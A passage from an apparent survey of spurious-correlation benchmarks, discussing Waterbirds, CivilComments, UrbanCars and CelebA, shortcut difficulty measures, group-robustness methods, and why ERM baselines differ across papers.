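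Bell and colleagues checked $K$ by changing the datasets in ways that should make the shortcut more or less useful. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. It also rose when they added noise to the birds, although the birds' outlines stayed visible. Background noise did not lower $K$ in a version of Waterbirds where the background had no correlation with the label.

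The noise does not change the statistical link between background and label, because the counts in the four groups stay the same. The difficulty therefore depends both on how well the background predicts the label (predictivity) and on how easily the network can detect the background and the bird (availability).

Two new datasets, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants (AvP), have exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the same birds on urban and rural scenes, and its $K$ is also 1.32. AvP uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the region as the spurious attribute. A linear classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 predicted the region no better than chance, and AvP's $K$ is only 0.22. Evidently, having 56 examples in the smallest group does not create the Waterbirds problem unless the network can also easily detect the spurious attribute.

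Accuracy also varied across groups in AvP, which has no usable shortcut. Under ERM, the standard deviation across groups was 6.5 points, about half of the 12.7 points in Waterbirds. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but some of the gap between groups in Waterbirds probably comes from rare labels and small groups rather than from the background.

The group sizes and the 95% pairing seem to account for only part of the difficulty of Waterbirds. The choice of forest and lake backgrounds that look nothing alike also matters.

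### Spurious correlation or rare labels

Yang and colleagues separate the problems that a skewed dataset can cause. They describe an input $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, and use Bayes' rule to split the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

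A classifier's prediction depends on the evidence from the core features, the evidence from the attribute, and how common each label is. The evidence from the core features should stay the same when the data change. A spurious correlation distorts the evidence from the attribute, because the attribute is much more common with one label in training than it will be later. Attribute imbalance also affects this evidence, because some values of the attribute are rare. Class imbalance changes how common each label is, and the model learns to favour the more common one.

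They list Waterbirds as having all three problems. CivilComments, in their classification, has attribute imbalance and class imbalance but no spurious correlation.

Their measure of spurious correlation is the information that the attribute and label share, $I(A;Y)$, scaled by their entropies:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}.$$

It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The group counts given earlier yield about 0.67 for the Waterbirds training set and 0.01 for the CivilComments test comments. (The second figure counts a comment once for every identity it mentions and leaves out comments that mention none. Yang and colleagues apparently do the same, because their test set has 71,854 examples, exactly the sum of the group counts.)

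The experiments with edited comments and template sentences show that classifiers use identity mentions, even though the value is only 0.01. The measure is calculated from the data alone, so it doesn't capture how easily a network can detect a weak cue. It does show that the group a comment mentions gives very little information about the comment's label, compared with how much the background gives about the type of bird.

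CivilComments may have a $K$ of 1.00 because toxic comments are rare. Weighting examples by group size also gives more weight to rare labels, and under ERM the worst group usually consists of toxic comments. If toxic comments were rare enough, $K$ would therefore be high even if identity mentions played no part. Waterbirds has a control, AvP, which has the same label imbalance but a much lower $K$. Nobody has built a similar control for CivilComments, so we can't yet use its $K$ to separate reliance on identity mentions from a general tendency to label comments non-toxic.

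The methods' scores also suggest that label imbalance affects worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Among methods that don't use group labels, the three best all adjust for label frequency in some way. They reached worst-group accuracies of 67.3% to 68.6%, compared with 63.2% for ERM. Fully reweighting the labels, however, lowered worst-group accuracy to 59.3%, probably because the model then flagged so many harmless comments that one of the non-toxic groups became the worst.

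Worst-group accuracy also does not measure how often a "toxic" verdict is correct. On the datasets that Yang and colleagues plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A method can therefore rank higher by flagging more comments, which a moderator may not consider an improvement.

### Images with more than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, but real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study the effect of multiple shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with a second object added, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently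 of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

A ResNet-50 trained by ERM had 97.6% accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set. The table shows how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading.

| Method | Cues labelled for training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
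| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With ERM, one misleading cue lowers accuracy by 11 to 15 points, and two lower it by 69, far more than the two separate drops combined. A correct cue mostly makes up for a misleading one. When a method suppresses the labelled cue, the network relies more on the unlabelled one. Group DRO with background labels cut the drop from a misleading background by almost three quarters, but more than doubled the drop from a misleading object.

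In every row, accuracy on images where both cues mislead was higher than with ERM, sometimes by a wide margin. Someone who looked only at worst-group accuracy would therefore see an improvement and miss the increased reliance on the second cue.

Methods that infer the groups from a first model's mistakes had the same problem. After one epoch, the ERM network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when the first model stopped after one epoch, and did the reverse when it stopped after two.

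CivilComments is closer to UrbanCars than to Waterbirds in this respect. BERT relied on insults and the word "you" as well as on identity terms, but only identity mentions define the benchmark's groups. If a method shifted a model's reliance from "Muslim" to "you", worst-group accuracy might not reveal it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects more generally that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, and do not establish that it uses features relevant to the task. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edited examples changes only some of them.

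### Changing the contents of the minority group

The usual Waterbirds test changes how common each group is but keeps the same mixture of species within it. Jo and colleagues' harder version also changes the species, so that the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. They made a similar change to CelebA, where the blond men never wear glasses in training and always wear them in testing. All the methods in the table use group labels. LISA trains on blends of two examples, and PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages. The version of last-layer retraining in the table uses training examples.

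| Method | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, new species | CelebA, usual | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

The four methods score within 1.4 points of each other on the usual Waterbirds test, but almost 13 points apart on a harder version with new species. The true drops in score between the two versions are probably somewhat larger than those measured, because only the harder version has corrected labels. With corrected labels in both, group DRO drops 2.4 points.

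The losses on CelebA are much larger, at about 35 points for PDE and 29 to 30 for the others. Glasses may have become a second shortcut, because once the blond men with glasses are removed from the training set, every remaining man with glasses has non-blond hair. Waterbirds is less affected because the network still sees plenty of seabirds on water and can learn what they look like. The CelebA test also uses few images, since most of the blond men in the test set don't wear glasses, and PDE's score varied by 11 points between runs. Still, a loss of about 30 points in all four methods is hard to attribute to chance.

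### Why ERM baselines on Waterbirds differ

Papers usually report how much a method improves on ERM, so the result also depends on the ERM score. Published ERM scores for the same dataset and a pretrained ResNet-50 differ a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the higher scores, 70.7%.

| Source | ERM, worst group | Basis for choosing settings |
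|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard | 60.0% | standard settings, 300 epochs |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% ± 0.3 | worst-group validation accuracy |
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | 63.7% | worst-group validation accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% ± 4.7 | worst-class validation accuracy, 16 settings |
| Wei and colleagues | 70.7% ± 3.3 | validation set with group labels |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | worst-group validation accuracy, 50 settings |

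Some of this variation is chance. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points between runs, two teams that followed the same recipe and averaged three runs each would typically differ by about 4 points, so the difference between 69.1% and 70.7% could easily be chance.

In the original experiments, changing the stopping point and the weight penalty moved worst-group accuracy between 6.7% and 60.0%, while average accuracy changed by less than four points. A team that tunes for average accuracy may therefore pick settings that are bad for the worst group. A team that tunes for worst-group accuracy will do better the more settings it tries, and Idrissi and colleagues tried many.

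Tuning of that kind needs a validation set with group labels, but leaving out the labels doesn't remove the advantage on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues chose settings by the accuracy of the worse class, which doesn't require background labels. Because the backgrounds in the validation set are balanced, a model that relies on them still scores lower on this measure.

Methods can also benefit directly from the Waterbirds validation set. Yang and colleagues compared last-layer retraining on the validation set with a similar method that uses class-balanced training data instead. Without group labels, last-layer retraining on the validation set reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, and the other method reached 76.3%. On CivilComments, where the validation comments have much the same correlations as the training comments, last-layer retraining reached only 64.4%, and the other method reached 67.8%. The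 advantage of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds therefore seems to come largely from how Sagawa and colleagues built the validation set. This may also partly explain why rankings on Waterbirds don't carry over to other benchmarks.

For developers without group labels, selecting models by worst-class accuracy is still much better than selecting them by average accuracy. On CivilComments, where the validation set doesn't help in this way, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 3.2 points below the best possible choice, while selecting by average accuracy gave one 13.7 points below.

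Depending on the baseline, the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with last-layer retraining is a gain of anywhere from 7 to 33 points.

### The case for the benchmarks

Li and colleagues want researchers to stop assuming a single shortcut, but they still call the Waterbirds design "a useful simplified setting". Its simplicity lets researchers change one thing at a time. For example, Bell and colleagues replaced the lakes and forests with streets and fields, kept everything else the same, and found the same $K$.

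The failure also appears in every ERM baseline in the table, though its size varies. Wei and colleagues measured 98.1% accuracy on average but 70.7% on the worst group, and even the best-tuned baseline misclassified about one in seven images in the worst group. Because the effect persists across so many settings, it is a good subject for experiments on how networks learn shortcuts.

Similar failures occur in datasets that were not built to contain a spurious correlation. Li and colleagues noticed that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a transparent watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy across all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP, used without training on ImageNet, lost only 4 to 5 percentage points, but it also recognised cartons more often with the watermark.

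CivilComments can be defended on different grounds, because its comments are real and so is the harm when a filter removes someone's harmless remark about their religion. ERM's worst-group accuracy is also low there, at roughly 56% to 63% in several teams' experiments. But worst-group accuracy alone can't show whether a method reduces reliance on identity mentions. Besides the comparison with balanced labels, researchers would need to report error rates on harmless comments separately for each identity.
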